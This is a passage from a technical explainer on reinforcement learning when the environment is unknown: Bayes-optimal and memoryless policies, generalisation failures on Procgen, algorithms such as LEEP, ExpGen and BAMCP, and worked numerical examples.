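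The best memoryless policy may also be random in some states and deterministic in others. Ghosh and colleagues describe an agent that starts at the top of a branching tree and goes left or right at each level. The goal is equally likely to be the leftmost or the rightmost end point, and any other end point sends the agent back to the top. Randomness helps only at the top, where the agent doesn't know which way to go, so it should toss a coin there and then keep going in the same direction. It can do this without a memory because its position shows which way it turned. It succeeds on half of its descents, so it needs two on average. In a tree with ten levels of choices, an agent that also turned the wrong way one time in ten at the nine lower levels would need about five descents, and one that tossed a coin at every level would need 1,024.

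### An action that is wrong in every environment

Suppose an agent must open one of two doors, each equally likely to be the right one. The right door gives a reward of 1 and the wrong door gives a reward of −10. The agent may also look first, which gives a reward of −0.1 and shows it the right door. Guessing has an expected return of $0.5\times1-0.5\times10=-4.5$, while looking and then opening the right door has a return of 0.9.

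An agent that knew which door was correct would open it immediately and earn 1, so looking first is suboptimal in both possible environments. Yet looking is the best first action for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Designers would miss this action if they computed the optimal policy for each environment and combined those policies by majority vote, because none of them includes looking.

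The agent should look even when it is fairly confident. If it gives one door a probability $p$ of being right, opening that door immediately has an expected return of $p-10(1-p)=11p-10$. This exceeds the 0.9 return from looking only if $p$ is above about 0.991. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected return from opening the door is 0.45, half the return from looking.

The example simplifies the tiger problem, which *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) uses to illustrate actions that gather information. Behind one door is a tiger and behind the other a large reward. The agent can listen for a small penalty, but it hears the tiger on the correct side only 85 per cent of the time. Under the optimal policy, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, which makes it about 97 per cent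 sure where the tiger is, and then opens the other door. When the tiger is made less dangerous, the agent should listen only once, and eventually not at all.

Noise of this kind would also change the two-door example. If each look reduces the return by 0.1 and is right only 85 per cent of the time, the agent should keep looking until its looks have pointed to one door three more times than to the other. It then takes about 4.2 looks on average and has an expected return of about 0.52, compared with 0.9 when a single look reliably identifies the right door. Waiting for a lead of two would yield 0.40, because the agent would open the wrong door too often, and waiting for a lead of four would yield 0.42, because it would look too many times.

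Cassandra and colleagues also discuss a shortcut. The agent works out how good each action would be in each possible state if it could see the state, averages these values weighted by its belief about which state it is in, and takes the action with the highest average. This method assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after one step whatever the agent does. According to Cassandra and colleagues, the resulting policies never take actions to gain information.

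In the two-door example, however, the shortcut does choose to look, because it assigns 0.9 to looking and −4.5 to opening either door. But it gives no value to the information gained by looking, and it would value any other harmless delay in the same way. If the agent could also wait without penalty, the shortcut would assign waiting a value of 1, because it assumes the right door will be known at the next step, and the agent would wait forever.

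### Does the result survive when the agent has a memory?

Ghosh and colleagues claim more generally that Bayes-optimal behaviour may use actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. Their Proposition B.2 supports this with an example that has two equally likely environments, A and B, and three actions. "Stay" always gives a reward of 0. "Switch 1" gives 1 in A and −2 in B, and "switch 2" gives −2 in A and 1 in B. The optimal policy is to always use switch 1 in A and switch 2 in B. For a memoryless agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, each switch has an expected reward of −0.5, so its best policy is to always stay, even though staying is suboptimal in both environments.

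The proposition is correct, but it covers only memoryless policies. An agent that can see and remember its rewards would do better to try switch 1 once. The reward tells it which environment it is in, and from then on it earns 1 at every step. Its expected return is

$$-\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is positive for any discount factor above one third. At $\gamma=0.9$ the experiment is worth 8.5, compared with 0 for staying. This agent also never stays, so every action it takes is optimal in at least one of the two environments. The example therefore does not show that an agent with a memory would ever need an action that is suboptimal in both.

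The agent needs to see its rewards here. In the formal definition of the epistemic POMDP, the agent observes only the state, and A and B have identical transitions. Under this definition, an agent would learn nothing from switching, and its best policy would be to stay, even if it had a memory.

A larger penalty rescues the example for agents that do see their rewards. If a wrong switch costs $c$ instead of 2, a single trial has an expected immediate reward of $(1-c)/2$, and the knowledge it brings is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. Trying is a bad bet when

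$$c>\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold is 19. If the penalty for a wrong switch is 20, even an agent with a perfect memory should stay forever, although staying is suboptimal in both environments. So the general claim by Ghosh and colleagues is true, but with the rewards they chose it holds only for memoryless agents. The two-door example also supports the claim for agents with a memory, but only for the first action, because after looking, the agent opens the door it would have opened if it had known the answer from the start.

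### When the agent can ignore which environment it is in

An agent loses nothing by not knowing its environment if a single policy is optimal in every environment it considers possible. As Ghosh and colleagues note, it can simply follow that policy. For example, a robot may not know how much its battery will drain on the way to a charging station, but if the shortest route is best at any rate of drain, it should take that route. The agent then needs no memory, randomisation or experiments, because the optimal policy for a known MDP needs none of them.

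The environments can differ greatly and still meet this condition, as long as the best action is the same in all of them. Even a small difference can matter if it changes the best action. Ghosh and colleagues also show that it isn't enough for a policy to be optimal in most of the environments, however large the majority. In the two-door example, when the agent is 95 per cent confident, opening the favoured door at once is the optimal policy in the more probable environment. The agent should still look first, because the penalty for a mistake in the other environment is so large.

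### How much a memoryless policy can lose

Designers may want a memoryless policy even when they know history would help. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that storing a history-dependent policy takes exponentially large space, which generally makes it impractical. For latent MDPs with $M$ environments, Kwon and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy achieves at least $1/M$ of the return of the best history-dependent policy.

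A short argument proves it. Let $J_m^*$ be the highest return that any policy can earn in environment $m$, and let $w_m$ be the probability of that environment. The best history-dependent policy has an expected return $V^*$ that cannot exceed the sum of the $M$ terms $w_m J_m^*$. At least one of these terms, say the one for environment $k$, must be at least $V^*/M$. The optimal policy for environment $k$ needs no memory. It earns $J_k^*$ there, and if rewards are never negative, it cannot lose anything in the other environments. Its expected return is therefore at least

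$$w_k J_k^*\;\ge\;\frac{V^*}{M}$$

Kwon and colleagues assume for simplicity that all the environments are equally likely, but the argument works for any weights. When episodes have a fixed length, the agent must also see how many steps are left. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step of work and can end the episode at any time by cashing out for 2. With ten steps, it should work nine times and then cash out, for a total of 11. A policy that always does the same thing earns at most 10, even though there is only one environment and the bound with $M=1$ would guarantee the optimum. Including the step number in the state solves this.

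The requirement that rewards are never negative is just as important. In the example from Proposition B.2 with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy with a memory earns 8.5 and the best memoryless policy earns 0, well short of the guaranteed half. Adding 2 to every reward would remove the negative values without changing which policy is best. The returns would become 28.5 and 20, and the memoryless policy would achieve 70 per cent of the optimum. The absolute loss is 8.5 either way, so the percentage depends partly on where the designers set the reward's zero point.

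Even with non-negative rewards, a memoryless policy can lose nearly as much as the bound allows. For example, there might be ten equally likely environments and ten buttons, with a different button giving a reward of 1 per press in each environment and the others giving nothing. A memoryless agent earns an average of 0.1 per press whatever it does, or 100 over 1,000 presses. An agent with a memory can try the buttons in turn until it finds the rewarded one, which wastes 4.5 presses on average, so it earns an average of 995.5.

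## Why do policies that master their training environments fail in new ones?

In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot zookeeper must find and feed the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in every zoo. It can also read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters live. The robot trains in a limited number of zoos and eventually learns to read all of their maps without error. Because the maps then work every time in those zoos, the robot learns to rely on them instead of peeking.

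The robot may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads 80 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. The designers cannot see this in its training return, because the robot makes no mistakes on maps it has learned. More practice in the same zoos would only strengthen its preference for maps. The designers could find out which strategy is better on average by testing the robot in zoos they had kept out of training. But the robot would still not have learned to follow the maps it can read and peek when it is unsure.

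### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested their clothing task in an experiment, training an agent on 10,000 pictures from FashionMNIST, a public collection of small images of clothing in ten categories. The agent again lost 1 point for each wrong guess, and the episode stopped after 20 guesses if none was right. They trained the agent with DQN (deep Q-network), in which a neural network learns to predict the return from each action and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

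When the DQN agent got a new picture wrong, it gave the same wrong answer until the episode ended. Two alternatives did as well as the DQN agent on the training pictures and better on new ones. One kept the DQN agent's first guess and then guessed at random. The other used a separately trained classifier and worked through the labels by elimination.

Suppose an agent's first guess is right for 90 per cent of new pictures. If the agent keeps repeating that guess, it makes 20 wrong guesses on each of the other pictures, an average of 2 per picture overall. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces the average to about 0.88. Ruling out each wrong label reduces it to 0.5, even if the agent tries the other nine labels in random order. The repeating agent would have to get its first guess right for 97.5 per cent of new pictures to do as well.

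The DQN agent does not learn to change its answer after a wrong guess, because such mistakes lose few points in training. It has learned the label of every training picture, so it can give the right answer immediately after a wrong guess and lose only 1 point. On a new picture, a wrong guess can lead to a loss of 20 points. Lack of practice cannot explain the failure, because the training data included every possible guess for every training picture. Ghosh and colleagues describe similar behaviour in mazes that the agent sees from above. If a policy without memory or randomness walks into a wall, the picture stays the same, so it walks into the wall again.

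Giving an agent memory does not by itself make it generalise to new environments. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained agents on 200 levels of Procgen's Maze game, where a solved maze earns 10 points. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that raises the probability of successful actions in small steps. An agent without memory averaged 9.1 points on the training mazes and 5.6 on new ones. An agent with memory averaged 9.5 and 5.4.

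In another experiment, they hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position. An agent with a memory learned to solve 85 per cent of its 128 training mazes, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. According to Zisselman and colleagues, it had memorised its routes through the training mazes. This would be sensible if no other mazes existed, since the agent could work out from its first few moves which maze it was in. It failed in new mazes because it had learned to distinguish between the training mazes rather than the wider set of possible mazes.

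Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare such policies to speed-running, in which a human player has memorised a level and prepares for every hazard before it appears. They prove that reusing a fixed set of levels changes the dynamics the agent experiences, regardless of how it explores. The next event depends on which training level the agent is in, and the agent's history can reveal which level that is.

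### A policy that is right 99 times in 100

An agent can also fail because it ignores an environment that is improbable but costly. In Proposition B.1 of Ghosh and colleagues, an agent can stay, which earns nothing, or switch. In environment A, which has a probability of 0.99, switching earns 1. In environment B, it costs 199. Always switching is optimal in A, so it is the right policy with probability 0.99. Its average reward per step is nevertheless

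$$0.99\times1-0.01\times199=-1$$

An agent that chooses at random switches half the time and averages −0.5, while one that always stays earns 0. Always switching does worse than choosing at random whenever the cost in B exceeds 99. If B had a smaller probability $\epsilon$, the threshold would be $1/\epsilon-1$, so a large enough cost would still reverse the ranking.

Training an agent only in the most probable environment will produce the policy that always switches. Designers may also do this by accident, because a random draw of 100 environments has a 37 per cent chance of not including B.

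Most of the loss in this example comes from repeating the mistake. An agent that can see and remember its rewards could switch once, then stay if the result was bad. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return would be about 7.9, compared with −10 for always switching. The penalty in B would have to exceed 990 before trying the switch once was worse, on average, than never switching.

### When randomness helps

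Making the agent's actions more random might prevent harmful repetition. Many algorithms do this by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, so the bonus discourages the agent from always doing the same thing.

In Proposition B.4, Ghosh and colleagues use the branching tree from the previous section to show how this can fail. The best memoryless policy chooses randomly only at the top and succeeds on half of its descents. If a policy also takes wrong turns at least 10 per cent of the time at every lower level, its success rate is at most about 19 per cent in a ten-level tree and below 7 per cent in a twenty-level one. A deterministic memoryless policy also fails, because it can reach only one of the two possible goals. The agent therefore needs to randomise where it is uncertain and act deterministically elsewhere.

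An entropy bonus makes an agent more random when its actions have similar predicted rewards. If the bonus has weight $\tau$ and one of two actions is worse by $\Delta$, the agent takes the worse action with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\tau})$. This is 10 per cent when $\Delta$ is about 2.2 times $\tau$, and much less when $\Delta$ is larger. But the predicted rewards may have little to do with how uncertain the agent is. The DQN agent in the clothing experiment, for instance, predicts that a wrong guess will lose 1 point whether it has seen the picture a thousand times or never.

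In one special case, an entropy bonus gives exactly the right amount of randomness (Proposition B.3). Following Eysenbach and Levine, Ghosh and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly guesses which of several actions is correct. Suppose designers train it on a substitute task where action $k$ earns $r_k$ and ends the episode. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the agent chooses action $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_k}$. By the square-root rule, this is the best memoryless policy for the original task if the probability that $k$ is correct is proportional to $e^{2r_k}$.

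If the probabilities of "shirt", "coat" and "dress" are 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49, as in the earlier example, rewards of $\ln 6$, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 2$ would produce the correct guessing probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. But to choose these rewards, the designers would already have to know how uncertain the agent should be about each label.

### Learning from resampled levels

Ghosh and colleagues tried to estimate that uncertainty from the training levels. Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains several policies on slightly different sets of levels and treats disagreement among the policies as a sign of uncertainty.

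It starts by drawing levels at random from the training set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. With 200 training levels, each new set leaves out about 73 of them and includes some of the others more than once. LEEP creates four such sets and trains a policy on each with PPO. It then combines the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

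$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

If all four policies choose "left", so does the combined policy. If three are certain of "left" and one is certain of "right", the combined policy chooses each with equal probability, whereas an average would go left 75 per cent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum because the best policy may need actions that most of the individual policies reject.

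During training, each policy also pays a penalty for differing from the combined policy. LEEP measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they diverge. The reason for the penalty is a lower bound on the combined policy's return. If $J_i(\pi_i)$ is the return of policy $i$ in its own environment and rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, then

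$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i(\pi_i)\;-\;\frac{\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_i}\Bigl[\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)}\Bigr]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the combined policy's average return over the $n$ environments. The second term limits what the agent can lose by following $\pi$ instead of $\pi_i$. One different action can change the return by at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the discount weights over an episode sum to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining factor comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. The bound is high if each policy does well in its own environment and one policy can imitate all of them.

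The bound motivates the design but guarantees little in practice. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The maximum return is then 100, but the factor in front of the second term is about 14,000. If the square root of the KL divergence averages 0.01, the bound subtracts 141, which is more than the maximum return, so the bound is useless. For four policies, the theory would require a penalty weight of about 3,500, but the experiments used 1. Four samples also represent the agent's uncertainty only roughly. They have a 96 per cent chance of missing an environment whose probability is 1 per cent.

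### How well LEEP worked

In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier researchers had found large gaps between training and test scores. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish with less variation between runs. The PPO agents already had an entropy bonus, so added randomness alone does not explain LEEP's advantage. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

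The experimenters also changed parts of LEEP to see which mattered. Four separately trained policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so using several policies explained only part of the improvement. Averaging the policies' probabilities worked worse than taking the maximum. Distral, an older algorithm that also links several policies but aims to speed up training on known tasks, did not improve performance on new levels.

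When Zisselman and colleagues ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, it scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and BigFish and lower in the other 13. In StarPilot it scored 3.2 on new levels, compared with 24.9 for PPO, and in Miner it scored 1.1, compared with 7.8. Its training scores in those two games were just as poor, so it had not learned even the training levels well. LEEP's four policies share the training steps that PPO uses for one, but this probably doesn't fully explain the poor scores, since doubling the steps did not help in Miner.

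### Is the agent looking at the wrong things?

An agent may fail in a new level because it has learned to rely on irrelevant details, such as the background colour. Researchers who favour this explanation try to make policies invariant to details that do not affect the right action. IDAAC, for example, trains the network to discard information that reveals how far an episode has progressed, and separates learning what to do from learning how much reward to expect. On new levels of BigFish, where fish vary in colour, it scored 18.5 and PPO scored 2.9, but in Maze both scored 5.6.

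The layout of a maze is relevant because the right route depends on it. Zisselman and colleagues designed their hidden-maze experiment to make this point. Hiding the layout removed nearly everything that distinguishes one maze from another, yet the agent still memorised the training mazes.

Better representations can reduce mistakes, but an agent will still make some, and its score depends on what it does after a mistake. In the clothing calculation, halving the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent would reduce the repeating agent's average from 2 wrong guesses to 1. Switching to elimination would reduce the average to 0.5, even if the agent's first guesses were no more accurate.

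### Has the agent explored enough in training?

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents also generalise poorly because they explore too little during training. In their simplest example, a five-by-five grid, the agent always starts training in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. In the test, it starts in the bottom left corner. The agent stores a separate value for each action in each square and uses no neural network, so its poor generalisation cannot be due to a poor representation.

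One agent acted at random with a fixed probability and otherwise took the action with the highest value. It learned the route along the top row but often failed from the new starting square, even at 90 per cent, the probability that gave the best test results. Another agent added a bonus to actions it had rarely tried, so it visited the rest of the grid and reliably found the best route in the test. A similar difference appeared in a larger grid where wind sometimes blew the agent off course during the test.

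Factors other than exploration also helped. Two other algorithms explored in simple ways but did better than the first agent, probably because they updated every step of a route as soon as they reached the goal. They still did worse than the agent with the bonus. The 2024 paper *Explore-Go* argues that in larger problems, part of the benefit of exploration comes from better representations, since an agent that sees more situations also learns more general features. It therefore treats the two explanations as less separate than Jiang and colleagues do.

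This account applies when the training environments contain information that the agent needs but has not collected. In the grid, the agent could have learned the whole map. In the FashionMNIST experiment, the training data already included every guess for every training picture, so the agent could not have learned anything about the new pictures by exploring further. Ghosh and colleagues describe the uncertainty that remains after the agent has learned everything it can from its training environments.

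Jiang and colleagues applied their idea to Procgen with an algorithm called EDE. Several networks predict the return from each action, and during training the agent prefers actions on which their predictions disagree. EDE did very well in BigFish and Dodgeball. But in Heist it scored 7.2 on training levels and 1.5 on new ones, so extensive exploration in training did not prevent a large drop in performance on new levels.

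### Exploring in the new environment

Zisselman and colleagues let the agent explore during the test. Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains ten policies to earn reward and one more to explore. The exploring policy has a memory and earns reward in training for reaching states that look different from those it has already visited in the episode. In a new level, ExpGen follows the reward-seeking policies when enough of them agree on an action. When they disagree, it explores for a few steps to try to reach a state where they agree again.

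This works because the exploring policy generalises well. After training on 200 mazes, its exploration reward was only 1.7 per cent lower in new mazes than in the training mazes. An agent trained to reach the goal scored 38.8 per cent lower in new mazes. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorise because it does not depend on where the reward is.

The following test scores come from agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Jiang and colleagues report the EDE scores, and Zisselman and colleagues report the others.

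| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | EDE | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 13.3 | 2.9 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 0.7 | 8.0 |

No single explanation fits all of these games. In Maze and Heist, the largest improvements come from LEEP and ExpGen, which change the agent's behaviour when its policies disagree, as the partial-observability account predicts for games where each new layout requires a different route. IDAAC's large advantage in Plunder suggests that irrelevant details matter more there, and EDE's large advantage in Dodgeball suggests the same of missing experience. EDE's score in Miner is not evidence about generalisation, because EDE scored only 1.1 even on the training levels.

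In another Maze experiment, Zisselman and colleagues replaced ExpGen's exploring policy with random actions, and its score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's 5.6. Most of ExpGen's improvement over PPO in this game therefore comes from exploring competently, and only a small part comes from recognising uncertainty.

ExpGen still falls short of the best policy for an unknown environment because it does not track how likely it is to be in each possible environment or weigh the downsides of exploring against the value of what it might learn. A wrong turn in a maze wastes only a little time, but Zisselman and colleagues warn that agents should explore more carefully where a single mistake could be disastrous.

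### Where Procgen stands now

Agents trained on 200 Procgen levels still score far below the maximum on new ones. Researchers often rescale the scores so that 0 is a trivial policy and 1 is close to the highest possible score. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an average of 0.40 for its new method and 0.33 for PPO. Rescaling the 2023 results of Zisselman and colleagues in the same way gives about 0.58 for ExpGen combined with IDAAC, although that method uses many networks instead of one.

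Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with one that acts at random. After 25 million training steps, PPO agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels of Heist and 3.00 on new levels, where the random agent scored 3.15. What they had learned in training gave them no measurable advantage on new levels.

Keshari also examined the effect of randomness by running the same trained policies with the agent either drawing its action from the policy's probabilities or always taking the most probable action. After 8 million steps of training, drawing actions from the probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels of Miner, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 from random play. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action was better.

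The Miner result looks like the repeated mistakes Ghosh and colleagues describe, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. Always taking the most probable action also scored only about 1.2 on the training levels, so the policy had not mastered those either. Keshari suggests the agent may have been repeating failed routes but does not isolate the cause.

The choice between these two methods also affects how to interpret older results. Keshari checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects and found that all eleven that test on new levels draw actions at random from their trained policies, at least for PPO-type algorithms. Their scores therefore already include any benefit from this randomness.

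### How many training environments are enough?

With enough training environments, an agent can no longer do well by memorising them. A standard statistical argument gives a sufficient number. Suppose designers draw $N$ environments independently from the test distribution and choose among $K$ policies. Suppose also that they can calculate each policy's return exactly in every training environment, and that all returns lie between 0 and 1.

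For one policy chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average training return differs from the expected test return by more than $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. But the designers choose a policy after seeing the training results, so they need a guarantee that covers all $K$ policies at once. The probability that any of them breaks the limit is at most $K$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to have

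$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

An agent with two possible observations and two actions has only four deterministic memoryless policies, so about 250 environments are enough to estimate all their returns to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent has a memory and episodes last ten steps, it can choose its action separately after each of 2,046 possible sequences of observations. There are then $2^{2046}$ policies, and the formula gives about 71,000 environments. For episodes of twenty steps, it gives more than 72 million.

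These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and real training may need far fewer environments because it does not search through every possible policy. The calculation still shows why a memory can make memorisation easier, since a policy with one can respond to more details of the training environments, including some that will not recur. In Maze, adding a memory to PPO slightly raised the training score and slightly lowered the test score.

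Bertran and colleagues also bound the gap between training and test returns in terms of the number of training levels. They relate the gap to how much information the agent retains about particular levels, so a policy that ignores details specific to each level should generalise better. Zisselman and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman that uses algorithmic stability instead. A training method is stable if replacing one training environment hardly changes the policy it produces. Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective, can make a method stable.

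Designers can also reduce the number of environments they need by using what they know about how environments differ. If that knowledge lets them narrow the choice to 1,000 policies before training, the formula requires only about 530 environments, even if all the policies have a memory.

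## How can the best policy be planned, and how hard is it?

An agent can plan for an unknown environment by working backwards from its last step, just as it would for a known one. Suppose it can pull one of two levers at each step. (Researchers call the levers arms, after slot machines, and the whole problem a bandit.) The safe arm always pays 0.6. The other arm pays 1 with an unknown probability $p$ and otherwise pays nothing. The agent starts with a uniform prior over $p$, so after $s$ successes and $f$ failures it estimates the chance of success as

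$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

With three pulls in total, suppose it tries the unknown arm first. If that pull succeeds, its estimate rises to 2/3. A second pull of the same arm may then succeed, which raises the estimate to 3/4, so the agent stays. If the second pull fails, the estimate falls to 1/2 and the agent switches to the safe arm. The last two pulls are therefore worth $\frac23(1+0.75)+\frac13\times0.6=1.367$, more than the 1.2 from two safe pulls. If the first pull fails, the agent should take the safe 1.2. Starting on the unknown arm is therefore worth

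$$\tfrac12(1+1.367)+\tfrac12\times1.2=1.783$$

which is slightly less than the 1.8 from three safe pulls. With four pulls, the same calculation gives $\frac12(1+2.067)+\frac12\times1.8=2.433$ for the unknown arm and 2.4 for the safe one, so the agent should explore.

The first pull of the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the safe arm's 0.6. If the pull succeeds, the agent can then expect to beat the safe arm by 0.167 over two remaining pulls or by 0.267 over three. The pull succeeds half the time, so the average gains are 0.083 and 0.133, and only the second exceeds the initial loss of 0.1.

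A discount factor acts as a softer deadline. For discounted bandits with independent arms, planners can calculate a number called the Gittins index for each arm separately, and the best policy always pulls the arm with the highest index. The index is the fixed payment per pull that would be just as attractive as the arm. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives an example in which the discount factor is 0.95, the safe arm pays 0.5, and the agent estimates the other arm's chance of success at 17/36, or 0.472. The uncertain arm's index is 0.5044, which is above 0.5, so the agent should pull it despite the lower estimate. Pulling the safe arm first would reduce the expected return only slightly, from 10.088 to 10.084.

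### From two arms to a whole environment

The uniform prior is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The Dirichlet counts described earlier do the same for every possible transition in a finite MDP. The counts are easy to update, but the planner needs a value for every belief they can represent.

An environment with two states and two actions has eight transition counts. Each step can go four ways, so after 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories. Histories with the same counts lead to the same belief, so there are at most 888,030 distinct beliefs. After 100 steps, that maximum rises to about 26 billion. A five-by-five grid with four actions already has 2,500 counts, and no planner can list all the beliefs that the agent might reach in even a short walk.

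Independent Dirichlet counts also make learning slow. An agent that finds one floor tile slippery learns nothing about the next tile, because the two tiles have separate counts. A prior that links the tiles would let the agent learn faster, but updating the belief could then require a long calculation.

### Searching part of the tree

Planners can avoid listing every belief by looking ahead only from the agent's present situation. The possible futures form a tree that branches at each action and again at each outcome. Sparse sampling, introduced by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, draws a fixed number $C$ of outcomes for each action. It repeats this from each sampled outcome down to depth $d$, then uses the Bellman equation to compute values from the end points back to the present. With $A$ actions, the tree has about $(AC)^d$ end points, however many states the environment has.

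That number still grows quickly. With four actions, five samples per action and a depth of 15, the tree has about $3\times10^{19}$ end points. Later versions therefore expand only the promising parts. One of them, BFS3, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each situation. It follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the outcome whose value is most uncertain.

Guez and colleagues avoid much of the remaining work with an algorithm called BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning). Before each real action, it runs many simulated episodes from the agent's current situation. One simulation goes as follows:

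1. BAMCP draws one complete environment from the agent's current belief.
2. It moves down the tree. At history $h$, it takes the action with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$
where $Q(h,a)$ is the average return so far after taking $a$ at $h$, and $N$ counts earlier visits. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.
3. The sampled environment determines each next state.
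4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, BAMCP adds it and finishes the episode with a simple default policy in the same sampled environment.
5. It updates the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

The belief changes along each path in the tree, yet BAMCP never updates it during a simulation. The two-arm problem shows why this works. BAMCP draws $p$ uniformly at the start of each simulation. The simulations that pass through a success on the first pull include more high values of $p$ than low ones, since high values succeed more often. The average of $p$ among them is

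$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac23$$

which is exactly the agent's estimate after one success. Guez and colleagues prove that the same filtering produces the correct belief at every point in the tree. The proof requires that the choice of action depend on the simulated history and not on the sampled environment. A simulated agent that could see $p$ would choose the better arm immediately and never need to explore.

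BAMCP also avoids drawing parts of the environment that a simulation never visits, which made it 35 times faster in a large maze. As the number of simulations grows, its estimated values converge to those of the Bayes-optimal policy, up to a small error from cutting simulations short. The proof gives no useful guarantee when planning time is limited, and the search can take a long time to find a good plan in a part of the tree where most returns are low.

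### How well BAMCP worked

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with other Bayesian planners on four small tasks, scoring each planner by its average total reward. The agent had at most 0.25 seconds to plan each step in the nine-state Double-loop task, 1 second in the two grids and 1.5 seconds in a 264-state maze with three flags to collect.

| Planner | Double-loop | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
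|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 184.6 |

SBOSS samples several environments and combines them optimistically, while BEB plans in the average environment with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The experimenters tuned the other planners for each task but used the same exploration constant for BAMCP on every task, which if anything gave the other planners an advantage. BAMCP's lead was negligible in Double-loop, but in the larger grid it scored 1.5 times as much as the next best planner.

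BFS3 did badly in the maze because rewards come only after a long sequence of moves. Its upper bounds stay too high until the search has covered every path of that length, even if one simulation finds a reward. BAMCP averages the returns from its simulations, so one successful simulation immediately draws the search towards that path. More planning time helped BAMCP but not BEB, and SBOSS did worse with more samples because it became too optimistic and explored too much.

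In another experiment, the agent collected rewards on an infinite grid where each row and column had its own hidden richness, so a reward in one square was evidence about other squares in the same row and column. BAMCP could plan there because it sampled the richness of only the rows and columns that each simulation needed. Swapping the priors for rows and columns reduced the reward the agent collected, so good planning did not make up for a wrong prior.

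### Acting on one sample

Posterior sampling requires much less planning. The agent draws one environment from its belief, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then updates its belief and draws again. Thompson introduced the method in 1933, and Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000. Guez and colleagues quote a score of 377 for Strens's version in Double-loop, not far below BAMCP.

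BAMCP also draws one environment at a time, but it evaluates each action over many draws, without telling the simulated agent which environment was drawn. Posterior sampling solves the drawn environment as if the agent knew it was the real one, so it never takes an action that is useful only for gaining information. In the earlier two-door problem, it would open the door that is best in the environment it drew and earn −4.5 on average, while the Bayes-optimal policy looks first and earns 0.9.

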